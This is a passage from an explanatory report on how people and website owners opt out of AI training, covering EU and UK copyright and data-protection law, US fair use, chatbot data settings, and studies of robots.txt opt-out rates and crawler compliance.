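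Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its copyright chapter commits signatories to obey robots.txt and other widely accepted machine-readable signals when crawling, and not to bypass paywalls or collect material from piracy sites. They must also name a contact for complaints, so small copyright owners have someone to write to. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral signed the code. Meta declined, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but both still have to obey the Act.

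### What counts as machine-readable?

*Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) describes three technical forms of reservation. An owner can name AI crawlers in robots.txt. She can publish a file or tag in the TDM Reservation Protocol, a format designed for this exception. She can also add a line such as `Content-Signal: ai-train=no` to robots.txt, using a format that the internet company Cloudflare introduced in 2025. Courts disagree about a fourth form, an ordinary sentence in a website's terms of use.

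#### *Kneschke v. LAION*

Robert Kneschke, a German stock photographer, sued LAION, a non-profit association that had built a free dataset of 5.85 billion images paired with captions. The dataset contains only links to the pictures, but LAION downloaded each picture while building it so that software could check whether the caption matched. One of Kneschke's pictures came from the website of a picture agency whose terms prohibited automated programs from downloading or scraping its content.

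In September 2024, the Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION under the research exception, which applies even when rights holders have reserved their rights. The judges also discussed the agency's terms, although they did not need to. They were inclined to accept a reservation in plain English as machine-readable because current AI can understand it. They thought it would be contradictory to let developers build systems that understand language but not require those systems to read a refusal.

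In December 2025, Hamburg's appeal court also ruled for LAION but took the opposite view of the terms. It held that the general mining exception covered LAION's copy too, because a reservation must be one that software can act on automatically. Kneschke had not shown that software could do this with ordinary prose in 2021, when LAION made its copy.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard the case on 3 September 2026, as dpa-AFX's *Streit um KI-Datensatz* (2026) reported. It will rule on 17 December, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026).

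The appeal court's reasoning depends on the technology of 2021, so the same sentence on a website today might count as a valid refusal. Cost is no longer much of an obstacle to checking for one. If a crawler visited ten million sites, each with a terms page of 5,000 tokens (the word fragments by which AI companies charge), and a small model cost five cents per million tokens, reading every page once would cost $2,500.

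A better argument against relying on opt-outs written in prose is that programs can make mistakes when finding and interpreting them. A program has to find the right page, then work out whether a ban on "scraping" also covers search engines and whether the website's operator owns the pictures on it. The dispute affects few sites at present, since Lawenda estimates that fewer than one in a thousand sites in the five countries studied has such an opt-out in its terms.

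#### Other courts

A refusal in robots.txt can also fail if it leaves out the crawler that visits the site. In *DPG Media v. HowardsHome* (2024), Dutch newspaper publishers sued a news-monitoring company that scanned their sites. Their robots.txt files barred several AI crawlers, including OpenAI's, but not the one HowardsHome used. The Amsterdam court held that the publishers had not validly reserved their rights against HowardsHome. An owner who lists crawlers by name therefore has to know every crawler that might visit and add new ones as they appear.

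A Danish court was more generous in *BoligPortal v. ReData*, accepting text in a public policy page as a valid reservation, according to the law firm Garrigues. The same text on a photographer's website might therefore reserve her rights in Copenhagen but not in Hamburg. Garrigues warns that the rule cannot work uniformly across the EU if its meaning varies from country to country.

#### *Like Company v. Google*

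The EU's Court of Justice could settle the question for all member states, but its first case on generative AI may not. Like Company, which runs ad-funded Hungarian news websites, sued Google in Budapest, alleging that Google had used its articles to train Gemini's models and had reproduced them in the chatbot's answers. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) describes Like Company's example. A user asked Gemini to summarise an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton, and Gemini gave the dimensions of a special pool, which the article never mentioned.

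On 3 November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an advocate general who advises the Court of Justice of the European Union, published his proposed answer. According to the Court's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he advised the judges not to answer the questions about training. He saw no evidence that Google had trained on Like Company's articles, and he did not think training was an "online use", the only kind of use that the special right of press publishers covers.

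Advocate General Szpunar gave an opinion on training anyway, though he warns in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) that some of his views on these side questions are provisional. He thinks the mining exception generally permits training on protected works. According to KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026), he says a company may not take material from obviously illegal sources or break through technical protection, and it must respect reservations. He accepts robots.txt as a way to make a reservation, including by listing Google-Extended, the name site owners can use there to keep their pages out of Gemini's training. Terms of use could also suffice if current crawlers can reliably interpret them. This position falls between those of the two Hamburg courts. It would make a refusal's validity depend on how well crawlers can interpret it when they read it.

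Szpunar points to the summary of training data that the AI Act requires companies to publish as a way for owners to find out whether a company obeyed a refusal. The summary is not much help to Brandt. Under the Commission's template, large companies have to list only the top 10 percent of the web domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken, so a narrator's small website will almost certainly be missing whether or not the company used it.

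Szpunar is stricter about answers that a chatbot writes from pages it has just fetched, known as grounding. Anyone may repeat the facts in an article, but the chatbot's provider may infringe the publisher's right if it gets around a paywall or technical block, or if the answer follows the article's wording so closely that readers no longer need the original. He rejected Google's argument that publishers who put articles online for free implicitly license this use. On his reading, a publisher who stays silent in effect permits training but not answers that closely retell its articles.

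In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, Schrepel (2026) doubts that publishers can use these rights. He counts 34 assumptions about the market in the opinion, 18 of them without a source. The central one is that publishers can bargain with Google, though no competition authority has found that they can. A publisher that depends on Google for readers may have a legal right to refuse but be afraid to use it.

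Szpunar's opinion does not bind the Court, though its judges often follow such opinions. They have begun deliberating but have not announced a judgment date.

### A single signal for everyone

#### The Commission's list

The European Commission has tried to settle what form an opt-out should take by drawing up a list of accepted signals. It asked copyright owners, AI companies and standards bodies which signals were workable and widely used. The consultation closed on 23 January 2026, two weeks later than planned, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on guidance on machine-readable opt-out protocols*. According to CADE's *Commission opens consultation on machine-readable copyright opt-out protocols under the AI Act*, the Commission planned to publish the signals that participants agreed on, expect AI companies to respect them, and review the list at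 least every two years.

Agreement on how to opt out has been hard to reach. CEPIC, an association of picture agencies, reports in *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We?* on an evaluation of seven protocols and strong disagreement in the responses. In October 2026 Creative Commons, which publishes free licences for sharing work, still complained that there was no agreed standard and that existing tools such as robots.txt were not being respected. Its *Key Issues* (2026), written for a later Commission consultation on copyright, proposed a common standard and an EU registry of opt-outs. Wham (2026), writing on behalf of the technology industry in *Copyright & AI*, argues that the Commission should leave the matter to international standards bodies, because mandatory opt-outs that don't work would make AI development more expensive.

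A registry would cover copies of a work on websites its creator doesn't control. Brandt can refuse training in her own site's robots.txt file, but that file has no effect on the sites where her publisher sells her audiobooks or the forum where a fan has uploaded two chapters. A study for the Commission, summarised by the law firm Pinsent Masons, found that technology for recognising a work after people share, reformat or rename it could help creators opt out effectively. Brandt could then register a recording once, and a company would check its collection against the registry before training. The company would have to check everything it collects, and somebody would have to verify that people register only what they own.

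#### The companies' proposal

While the Commission consulted, the companies moved by themselves. On 30 October 2026 Kevin Kelley, who works on standards at Anthropic, submitted a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that sets technical standards for the internet. It would let a site owner refuse training by every participating company with one entry in robots.txt. Sasson (2026), in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, reproduces an example from the draft:

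```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

With these lines, a site owner refuses training on everything except the press kit. A rule for all crawlers does not count as a refusal, so an owner who already blocks every crawler still has to add the new entry.

Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* that Anthropic is introducing support for the token now and Google plans to in 2027. In *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, OpenAI calls the effort voluntary, promises to implement it "in the coming months" and keeps its existing controls. Meta has made no commitment, though its spokesman Andy Stone wrote that it strongly supports publishers' ability to express preferences.

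AI companies will interpret the same opt-out line differently. Google will treat it as a Google-Extended block, which also keeps pages out of Gemini's grounding (Rijo, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*). A publisher therefore cannot use this signal to let Gemini cite its articles but not train on them. Microsoft lets sites set separate preferences for training and grounding. On 1 March 2027, it will stop treating its older NoArchive and NoCache tags as AI opt-outs, so owners who still rely on those tags will lose their opt-out.

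Abu-Fadel reports two main complaints from publishers' representatives. Alex Springer of SPUR, a publishers' standards coalition, objects that the draft treats training as permitted until the owner opts out. Paul Bannister of the media company Raptive calls the draft "window dressing" because the companies have not promised to avoid buying material from other scrapers or using Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Bannister's complaint is the more serious one for owners in Europe, where an opt-out rule already applies. A company could obey the signal with its own crawler and still get the page from someone else.

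In a separate dispute over search, publishers have long worried that they can't keep their articles out of Google's AI-written search answers without losing readers from ordinary search. Google now offers an opt-out, and the Commission asked publishers to give their views on it by 28 August, according to Stanciuc's *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use* (2026).

### Objecting to the use of personal data

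Brandt's brother, who read poems on a podcast, may own no copyright worth reserving. His recorded voice is still personal data (information about an identifiable person), and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers it even when it is public. Corvid needs a legal basis for using it. It could ask for his consent, but AI companies that collect data in bulk usually rely on "legitimate interests". For that basis to apply, the company must have a lawful purpose, its use of the data must be necessary for that purpose, and the person's interests must not outweigh the company's.

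A company that relies on legitimate interests must let people object under Article 21. If the brother objects for reasons relating to his own situation, Corvid must stop using his data, and in most cases erase it, unless it can demonstrate compelling grounds that override his interests. An objection to direct marketing always succeeds and needs no reasons. In December 2024 the EU's board of data protection authorities, the EDPB, accepted that legitimate interests can support AI training. It suggested that companies offer an unconditional opt-out to help their interests outweigh those of the people whose data they use.

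#### Meta's plan to train on public posts

In May 2024 Meta told European users of Facebook and Instagram that from 26 June it would train AI on their public posts, photos and comments. People who objected had to find a form and explain how the use affected them. On 6 June noyb, a privacy group founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, complained to data protection authorities in 11 countries. It argued mainly that Meta needed users' consent. In 2023 the EU Court of Justice had ruled that Meta could not rely on legitimate interests to personalise advertising without consent, and noyb thought a vaguer purpose such as AI should not be treated more leniently. It also called the objection process misleading and needlessly difficult.

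Meta paused the plan on 14 June at the request of the Irish Data Protection Commission, which supervises Meta across the EU. The company called the delay a step backwards for European innovation and did not concede that it needed consent.

In April 2025 Meta announced that it would start training its AI after all on 27 May, using adults' public posts and comments and people's conversations with its chatbot, but not private messages to friends and family. Users got a notice linking to a simpler objection form, on which giving reasons was optional, and Meta promised to honour every objection, including those from 2024. In practice this was the unconditional opt-out that the EDPB had suggested. On 14 May noyb formally demanded that Meta stop and threatened a collective lawsuit. A week later the Irish regulator published a statement listing the improvements Meta had made at its request, and asked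 the company for a report in October.

The consumer organisation of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an urgent order against Meta. The court refused on 23 May. In its provisional view, Meta had a legitimate interest and no milder method that would work as well. The court gave weight to the posts already being public and to users having weeks to object or make them private. It also accepted that Meta removed obvious identifiers such as names from the data.

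The hardest issue was sensitive information, such as health or religion, which the GDPR mostly bars companies from using. People post such information about others who have no account and received no notice. The court reasoned that for these people the ban takes effect when they ask for removal. Critics can fairly object that a ban that begins only on request is effectively an opt-out, and that people cannot request the removal of posts they have never seen.

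Meta began training on 27 May 2025. Hamburg's data protection authority dropped its plan for emergency measures, and in August a court in Schleswig-Holstein rejected a Dutch foundation's application for an urgent order because the foundation had applied too late. Both German courts ruled in urgent proceedings, so neither made a final decision on whether Meta needed consent.

Meta says in its notice that even after someone successfully objects, it may process information about them if they appear in a picture that someone else shares or are mentioned in someone else's post. Anyone who objected after 27 May 2025 was also too late to keep older posts out of training that had already taken place. X trained Grok on Europeans' posts through a setting that was on by default, and stopped using the disputed data only after the Irish regulator took it to court in August 2024.

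In November 2025, the Commission proposed writing both halves of this compromise into the GDPR. Companies could rely on legitimate interests to develop AI, and people would get an unconditional right to object. National governments have since worked on the wider package, and a compromise text from the Council of the European Union would amend fourteen articles of the regulation. With an unconditional right, people like Brandt's brother would not have to justify their objections, but they would still have to find out which companies held their data.

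### The United Kingdom

On paper, British law protects copyright owners more than the EU directive does. The British exception for data mining covers only non-commercial research, so a company that copies works in Britain to train a commercial model needs permission even from owners who have not objected.

A country's copyright law may not cover AI training done elsewhere. The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over its image generator, but during the trial it dropped its main claim about training because it could not show that the training had taken place in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court rejected Getty's argument that the finished model was an infringing copy brought into the country, because the model did not store the pictures. Getty received permission to appeal on that point.

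In December 2024 the government proposed to move to the European system, with an exception for commercial mining, a right to opt out, and new duties of transparency. It received more than 11,500 responses. Its progress report a year later gave the preferences of the roughly 10,000 people and organisations who had answered through the online survey:

| Option | Share in favour |
|---|---|
| Require licences in all cases | 88 percent |
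| Leave the law as it is | 7 percent |
| Allow mining unless the owner opts out (the government's preference) | 3 percent |
| Allow mining with few or no restrictions | 0.5 percent |

These figures do not measure public opinion, because people chose whether to respond, and musicians, authors and newspapers campaigned hard. But hardly any of the people most affected wanted the opt-out the government was offering.

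The House of Lords tried for months to add transparency rules to a data bill, but won only a promise of reports. In the main report, published in March 2026, the government said it no longer had a preferred option and would gather more evidence before changing the law. Companies therefore still have to ask permission first, but the requirement still doesn't cover models they train in other countries.

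British users of Facebook and Instagram can object to AI training much as users in the EU can, because Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU. Meta started training on their public posts in the autumn of 2024, after talking with the British regulator and simplifying the objection form.

### The United States

Americans have no general right to opt out of training. State privacy laws, including California's, let people stop companies from selling their data, but they largely exempt what people have made public. Whether copyright owners can stop companies from training on their work depends almost entirely on fair use, a defence that permits some copying without a licence. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market.

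A refusal barely affects whether a use counts as fair use. In 1989 the rap group 2 Live Crew asked to make a parody of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman" and released it even though the publisher said no. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), the Supreme Court explained that a refusal does not count against someone whose use is otherwise fair, because fair use requires no permission. The telephone call to Bette Midler's manager was some of the best evidence in her case, but an author who proved that they had turned down an AI company would gain almost nothing from it in a fair use dispute.

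The first rulings on generative AI came in June 2025, and both favoured the companies on training. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use, as was buying printed books and scanning them, but that keeping a library of millions of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 books. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had offered too little evidence that the training harmed the market for their books. He added that training without permission would be unlawful in many other cases, since a model can flood the market with competing works.

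Both judges refused to count lost licence fees for training as a harm to authors, reasoning that otherwise every owner could defeat fair use by asking for money. An author who would never license her books is therefore in the same position as one who would happily do so. Judges have been less generous to developers whose products compete directly with the source. In February 2025 a Delaware judge rejected the fair use defence of Ross Intelligence, which had copied material from the legal publisher Thomson Reuters to build a rival research tool. Ross appealed.

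US courts have also given little force to refusals posted on websites. The publisher Ziff Davis argued that OpenAI violated the federal ban on bypassing technical locks when it ignored robots.txt. Judge Sidney Stein dismissed that claim in December 2025, reasoning that the file, like a sign asking people to keep off the grass, does not control access. Terms of use can fail too. In 2024 Judge William Alsup dismissed X's claim against a company that had scraped its users' public posts in breach of its terms, partly because he found that X was trying to create a private copyright over material it did not own. In the US, a login page or paywall gives a website owner's refusal more legal force than a notice does.

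### Settings for chat data

People also supply training data when they talk to chatbots, and the company decides how to ask their permission and how they can respond. A Stanford University team led by Jennifer King examined the privacy policies of six large American developers in 2025 and found that all six used customers' chats for training by default, though some let people switch this off.

| Product | Setting, as of late 2025 | What it does not prevent |
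|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | "Improve the model for everyone", on by default | Training on a chat that the user rates with a thumbs up or down |
| Claude | "Help improve Claude", already switched on in the form that asked users to choose | Use of chats flagged for safety review |
| Gemini | "Keep Activity", on by default for adults | Storage for up to three years of chats that human reviewers have seen |

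Unlike free plans, business contracts usually exclude customers' data from training unless they agree to it. Business customers have more bargaining power than people on free plans because they can take a large account elsewhere.

Anthropic is the clearest example of a company that reversed a default. It had told consumer users of Claude that it did not train on their chats unless they gave feedback or a safety system flagged the conversation. On 28 August 2025 it announced that, if users allowed it, it would train on their new and resumed chats and keep them for five years instead of 30 days. Anthropic described the change as a choice that would help it build safer and more capable models. Existing users had until 28 September to decide, which Anthropic later extended to 8 October. After the deadline, they had to choose before they could continue using Claude.

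Anthropic's notice made everyone choose, which is better than changing the policy silently, but it put a large "Accept" button above a training switch that was in smaller type and already on. Someone who clicked the button to get back to work gave permission without deciding to. European law would not treat a pre-set switch as valid consent, though a company that relies on legitimate interests as its legal basis does not need consent. Users can change the setting later, but Anthropic cannot take their chats out of training that has already begun.

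### OpenAI's Media Manager

OpenAI made the most ambitious promise of any company in May 2024, when it announced Media Manager, a tool that would let creators identify their works and specify whether OpenAI could use them for training. The tool was meant to recognise text, images, audio and video across many sources, and OpenAI aimed to have it working by 2025. It would have gone much further than the company's earlier form for artists, who had to submit each picture they wanted excluded from future training separately.

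OpenAI did not release the tool by its deadline. On 1 January 2025 the news site TechCrunch reported that former employees did not remember the tool as a priority, and that a lawyer who had worked on it had moved to a part-time consulting role. OpenAI had not announced a new date. It may have found the task harder than expected, since it would have had to recognise altered copies and settle who owned them, as an EU registry would. OpenAI had promised the tool only in a blog post, so nothing obliged it to deliver and creators could not enforce the promise.

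The controls OpenAI described in October 2026, when it backed the shared signal, all work through robots.txt. They suit a newspaper with its own domain, but an illustrator whose drawings are on other people's websites has no robots.txt file to put a refusal in. Media Manager was supposed to help people in her position.

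## Does not opting out mean agreeing?

The illustrator whom Media Manager was supposed to help has not refused OpenAI because she has nowhere to register a refusal. Under an opt-out rule, she counts the same as someone who thought about it and was happy to contribute. Doing nothing is good evidence of agreement only when a person knows there is a choice and can refuse without much trouble or loss. Researchers have measured how often people refuse, who really wrote the refusals and what people lose by refusing.

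### How refusals spread

Website owners could not refuse OpenAI's training crawler by name until the company published the name, GPTBot, in August 2023, so their silence before then is not evidence that they agreed. Restrictions multiplied soon afterwards. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) audited about 14,000 websites whose text had gone into three large training datasets. Within a year, owners had fully closed off about 5 percent of the text in one of them, C4, and more than a quarter of its most important and best-maintained sources. Of the 2,000 sites that supplied the most text, 26.5 percent had restrictive rules, compared with 3.4 percent of a random sample.

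News sites have opted out the most. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao found in *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2026) that the share of reputable news sites blocking at least one AI crawler rose from 23 percent in September 2023 to nearly 60 percent in May 2025. The share among misinformation sites was 9.1 percent. A company that obeys every refusal therefore has easier access to misinformation than to journalism.

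Some of these refusals were opening positions in negotiations. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, counted 484 popular sites that dropped their rules against GPTBot between August 2023 and October 2024, many of them owned by publishers that had signed licensing deals with OpenAI. Deck (2026), in *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots*, reports that the newspaper's publisher now bars every bot except about 60 it has approved. Three of those belong to OpenAI, which has a licensing deal with the publisher's parent company. About 2 percent of 1,000 leading English-language publishers also bar all bots by default. Publishers like these manage crawler access deliberately, so a big newspaper that still admits GPTBot in 2026 has very probably chosen to.

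### The ordinary web

In October 2026, Lawenda visited every Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domain on lists drawn from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and 3,445,751 sites responded. Lawenda counted a site as opting out if its robots.txt barred a named AI crawler from the whole site, or if it used a newer signal such as `Content-Signal: ai-train=no`. A rule barring all crawlers did not count because it does not specifically mention AI use.

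Only 45,837 sites, or 1.3 percent, opted out. The rate ranged from 0.70 percent in Germany to 3.82 percent in the Czech Republic, but most of that gap is probably not due to Czechs being more worried about AI.

For many site owners, the company that hosts their site or supplies their shop software writes the robots.txt file, sometimes with an AI opt-out already in it. Lawenda traced this delegated consent by matching each file against such companies' templates. The companies' defaults produced 78 percent of the opt-outs on the Czech list, 71 percent on the Slovak one, and 15 to 20 percent on the other three.

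| Service | Setting | Share of its sites that opt out |
|---|---|---|
| IdoSell (Polish online shops) | On unless the owner changes it | 95.2 percent |
| Shoptet (Czech, Slovak and Hungarian online shops) | On unless the owner changes it | 60.3 to 67.0 percent |
| Cloudflare's managed robots.txt | Off until the owner switches it on | 0.32 to 2.09 percent |
| Squarespace | Off until the owner switches it on | 0.19 percent |

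Shoptet shows how much one company's default can affect a country's opt-out rate. Of every 1,000 Czech sites on Lawenda's list, about 38 opt out, and Shoptet's template wrote the signal on 30 of those. If Shoptet had left the setting blank and none of its shops had opted out themselves, the Czech rate would have been 0.84 percent, close to Germany's.

The change also seems to have come all at once. Lawenda compared archived copies of 25 Shoptet shops and found that the line appeared in 23 of them between August and September 2026. One company's decision more than quadrupled a country's refusal rate in about a month. Shop owners can change the setting, and about 1 percent of the shops carry a line that permits everything, but nobody has asked the other owners whether they know about the setting.

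### Sites that the lists miss

Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, so a site that bars its crawler, CCBot, rarely enters the archive or any list made from it. Because barring CCBot is a common way to refuse AI training, counting refusals from such a list undercounts them.

Lawenda could measure the error in one country, because the Slovak registry publishes all 493,505 of its domains. In a random sample of 10,000, 7,787 sites answered and 4.30 percent opted out, compared with 2.94 percent on the Slovak list. The list missed about a third of the country's opt-outs.

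The list also exaggerated the role of companies' defaults, which produced 71 percent of its opt-outs but only 30 percent of those in the random sample. This is probably because Shoptet's signal does not block CCBot, so its shops stay on the list, while sites whose owners block CCBot in their own files drop off it. The highest estimates of delegated consent are therefore probably too high, at least for Slovakia. The other four registries don't publish their domains, so the size of the error there is unknown.

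The study may undercount blocking, because Cloudflare can block AI crawlers in its own network, which leaves no trace in the files Lawenda collected. On inspection, 43 percent of the files that looked individual were machine-generated. After Lawenda discounted trivial differences between files, only two to four sites in 1,000 had an opt-out that someone seemed to have written for that site alone. Lawenda also formed the hypotheses after a first look at the data, so the study describes a pattern rather than testing a prediction.

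In each country, sites on a popularity ranking opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as unranked ones. Of the 131 German sites in the world's top 10,000, 31 percent opted out. Large sites may opt out more often because they have staff who understand robots.txt, or because they have more to protect and sell. These data cannot separate the two explanations.

### Artists who wanted to refuse

An online shop owner may not care whether a model learns from the shop's pages. Visual artists generally do care, so they are a better test of whether people who object manage to opt out.

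Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists, two thirds of whom called themselves professionals. Fifty-nine percent had never heard of robots.txt. After reading a short explanation, nearly all of those understood the idea, and 75 percent said they would probably use it. Of the 38 artists who had a personal website and already knew of robots.txt, 27 had not used it, most often because they did not know how. Nine of the 38 had no control over their site's robots.txt.

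The researchers then checked 1,182 artists' websites, using the directories of two American professional associations. Over three quarters ran on one of eight hosting services, and most of those services did not let customers edit robots.txt. Wix's paid version did, but none of the artists using it had edited the file. Squarespace offered a button that bars AI crawlers, and 49 of its 293 artists, or 17 percent, had pressed it.

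If 75 percent of those 293 artists wanted the block, as in the survey, that would be about 220 people. Only 49 had used the button, so the other 171, or 70 percent of the 244 who had left it alone, would be silent objectors. The true figure is probably lower. People overstate in surveys what they will do, and this survey reached artists through their own networks, where worried artists are easiest to find. Most had already taken steps against AI, commonly with Glaze, a protective tool that two of the study's authors helped create. If only half as many wanted the block, silent objectors would still be a quarter of the 244, a large share to count as agreeing.

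Lawenda found that 0.19 percent of Squarespace sites of all kinds in five European countries had used the same button, while the artists' rate was about 90 times as high. The two studies looked at different countries two years apart, and artists have heard more about AI training than most people. Even so, a gap that wide suggests that many ordinary site owners don't use the button because they don't much mind AI training.

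Some people also don't opt out because they believe refusing is pointless. Among the artists who were new to robots.txt, 77 percent doubted that AI companies would respect it. Liu and colleagues tested whether AI crawlers obey the file on two of their own small websites, one that barred all crawlers and one that barred AI crawlers by name. Over six months, nine AI crawlers visited unprompted, and seven obeyed, including the training crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. ByteDance's crawler read the file but did not obey it. OpenAI's user-triggered fetcher visited once without reading the file, though it obeyed when the researchers asked ChatGPT to visit.

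Apps in ChatGPT's store did much worse. The researchers prompted them to open the test pages and identified 23 outside crawlers behind the apps, 20 of which never requested robots.txt. The artists were roughly right about these apps but, judging from two small sites, too pessimistic about the big companies' training crawlers.

### What refusing costs

Some owners may understand the choice and still not opt out because refusing would lose them readers. Zhao and Berman, of Rutgers and the Wharton School, tried to measure that loss in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025). They studied 30 newspaper websites, 24 of which eventually blocked AI crawlers. Because the sites did so in different weeks, the researchers could compare each one's traffic before and after its block with traffic at sites that had not blocked crawlers, or had not yet done so.

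Within six weeks of blocking, weekly visits were about 7 percent lower than expected from the comparison. The median newspaper in the sample had about 25 million visits a week, so it would have lost about 1.8 million.

This estimate is fragile. Its margin of error runs from a loss of under 1 percent to one of about 13 percent. Two other sources of traffic data gave similar losses, but with margins of error that include zero. The effect was no longer statistically significant after about 20 weeks, and it did not appear among publishers ranked 101st to 500th by traffic. An earlier draft put the loss at 23 percent, the figure in PPC Land's *Blocking AI crawlers backfired*.

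The cause is uncertain too. Zhao and Berman think that chatbots mention a newspaper less often once it blocks them, so fewer people think of visiting it. But a block cannot change what an already trained model has learned, and few readers came from chatbots at the time. Even in December 2025, chatbots supplied less than 1 percent of publishers' page views from referrals, according to Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026). A 7 percent fall in six weeks therefore looks large for this explanation, and something else at these newspapers may account for part of it. Zhao and Berman did check for other causes, and found that traffic at the newspapers that blocked had not been falling faster beforehand and that 19 of the 24 had changed nothing else in robots.txt.

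The study covered rules against any AI crawler, up to May 2024, so it does not show what a site loses by refusing training alone. A site can now block GPTBot and still admit OpenAI's search crawler, but an owner who reads that blocking backfired may be unwilling to try it.

Some businesses have websites mainly so that people can find them. Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, read the robots.txt files of 569 startups in October 2026. Only 3.2 percent barred a training crawler and 0.5 percent a search crawler, while 82 percent named no AI crawler. The researchers run a company that measures how visible businesses are in AI answers. Some of the startups came close to agreeing explicitly. Rules naming GPTBot governed its access in 98 files, but only 11 sites barred it from any of the pages checked, so at least 87 companies had a rule for the crawler and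 let it in. Some of those rules may have come from templates.

### Asking people directly

Before Meta started training on Europeans' public posts in May 2025, the Icelandic Data Protection Authority's *Meta plans to use Facebook and Instagram data to train artificial intelligence* (2025) warned people that if they did nothing, Meta would assume they had agreed. Meta did not need to assume this, because its legal basis was legitimate interests rather than consent.

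The wishes of people who don't opt out still matter, because weighing a company's interests against theirs involves asking what they could reasonably expect. Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) describes the objection form as "easy to find, read, and use". The privacy group noyb, which fought Meta's plan to train AI on user data, paid Gallup to survey 1,000 Meta users in Germany. Its *only 7% of users want Meta to use their personal data* (2025) reports that 27 percent had not heard of the plan. Only 40 percent of Instagram users remembered the notice in the app, and 39 percent of Facebook users remembered the email.

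The headline 7 percent is a weak argument for opt-in, since people who do not mind a use would not necessarily say they want it. The figures on notices are harder to dismiss, even though noyb was threatening to sue, because people who never noticed they were being asked cannot have agreed by staying silent. noyb has had less success in law, and lists one of its complaints about the plan as lost after a decision by the Irish regulator in March 2026.

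By contrast, a poll reported by CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, found that Britons who support letting AI models learn from online content outnumber opponents by 14 percentage points, and by 37 points among people who use AI. But the Germans were considering their own posts, while the Britons were considering online content in general, most of which other people made. Neither result shows how people think a rule should treat those who don't reply.

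British authors, surveyed by the society that collects licence fees for them, were more specific. Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Authors Weigh In on AI Licensing in New Survey* reports that 77 percent did not know whether AI companies had used their work. They were not necessarily against training, but they wanted to be asked for permission (91 percent) and paid fairly (96 percent). About 81 percent would welcome a collective licence, and 72 percent wanted to keep a right to opt out. The society has an interest in licensing. Still, an author who would agree only if paid cannot express that by staying silent, and under an opt-out rule her silence counts as consent to unpaid use.

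### When the default is no

The same reasoning weakens many of the refusals. If a shopkeeper's silence is poor evidence of his views on AI training, so is a line that Shoptet writes into his robots.txt. He might be glad for a model to train on his catalogue. It is also unsettled whether such a line is a valid reservation in EU law. A platform's default affects more people than its customers, because a few companies now influence how much Czech, Slovak and Hungarian text is available for training models in those languages.

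The main argument for treating silence as refusal is that mistakes are easier to correct. If a company avoids the site of an owner who would have agreed, it can come back after the owner changes the setting, but it cannot easily remove an unwilling owner's pages from a finished model. Treating silence as refusal also gives AI companies, which have the staff and the money, a reason to seek people out and offer them something. Hutiri and colleagues want developers to assume that creators have refused until they say otherwise. They also want the system to check a creator's conditions both when collecting training data and each time a user makes a request.

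But the inertia that stops objectors from opting out would also stop willing people from opting in. When website owners have to switch on an opt-out, at most 2.1 percent do. If as few opted in, companies would lose access to nearly all ordinary web pages, including many whose owners do not mind.

Asking owners directly avoids both problems. Since July 2025, Cloudflare has asked the owners of new domains whether to block AI crawlers. As long as neither answer is already selected, an owner who answers has made a choice. A count of those answers would be better evidence of what owners want than any survey of robots.txt files.

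## Do AI companies' web crawlers obey a written no?

Whether an AI company's crawler obeys a site's robots.txt file depends largely on whether it is collecting training data or fetching a page for someone who has just asked a question. Site owners rely on the crawler's operator to comply, because robots.txt cannot block a crawler and carries little legal weight in the United States. Researchers can measure compliance using web server logs, which record the page requested, the sender's network address and the name the crawler gives.

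### Training crawlers

The big American companies' training crawlers obeyed the bans on Liu and colleagues' two small test sites. In 2025 a team at Duke University ran a much larger test, studying 36 websites over 40 days and counting 130 bots that identified themselves by name. The team tried three increasingly strict versions of robots.txt and separately watched sites whose files stayed the same.

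Bots obeyed less as the rules became stricter, for example when a file denied them access to certain pages. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to refuse outright. Operators give up much more by staying away than by following a mild rule, so one would expect this pattern if they comply when they have little to lose.

Obedience also varied by type of bot. Bots that gather data for search marketing obeyed most, search engines' own crawlers were among the worst, and AI assistants and AI data scrapers came in between. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) reports from the same study that AI search crawlers rarely checked the file at all. AI companies as a group were therefore not unusually disobedient, but averages over a whole type of bot are a poor guide to any one company.

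#### Impostors and disguises

Anyone can write a scraper that calls itself GPTBot, and the Duke team found that impostors explained some of the violations recorded under the names of bots that otherwise behaved well. If OpenAI sends 900 requests, all to permitted pages, and an impostor using its name sends 100 to forbidden pages, counting by name gives OpenAI a compliance rate of 90 percent instead of 100. Researchers can catch some impostors by checking whether a request came from an address that the company has published as its own, but not every company publishes its addresses.

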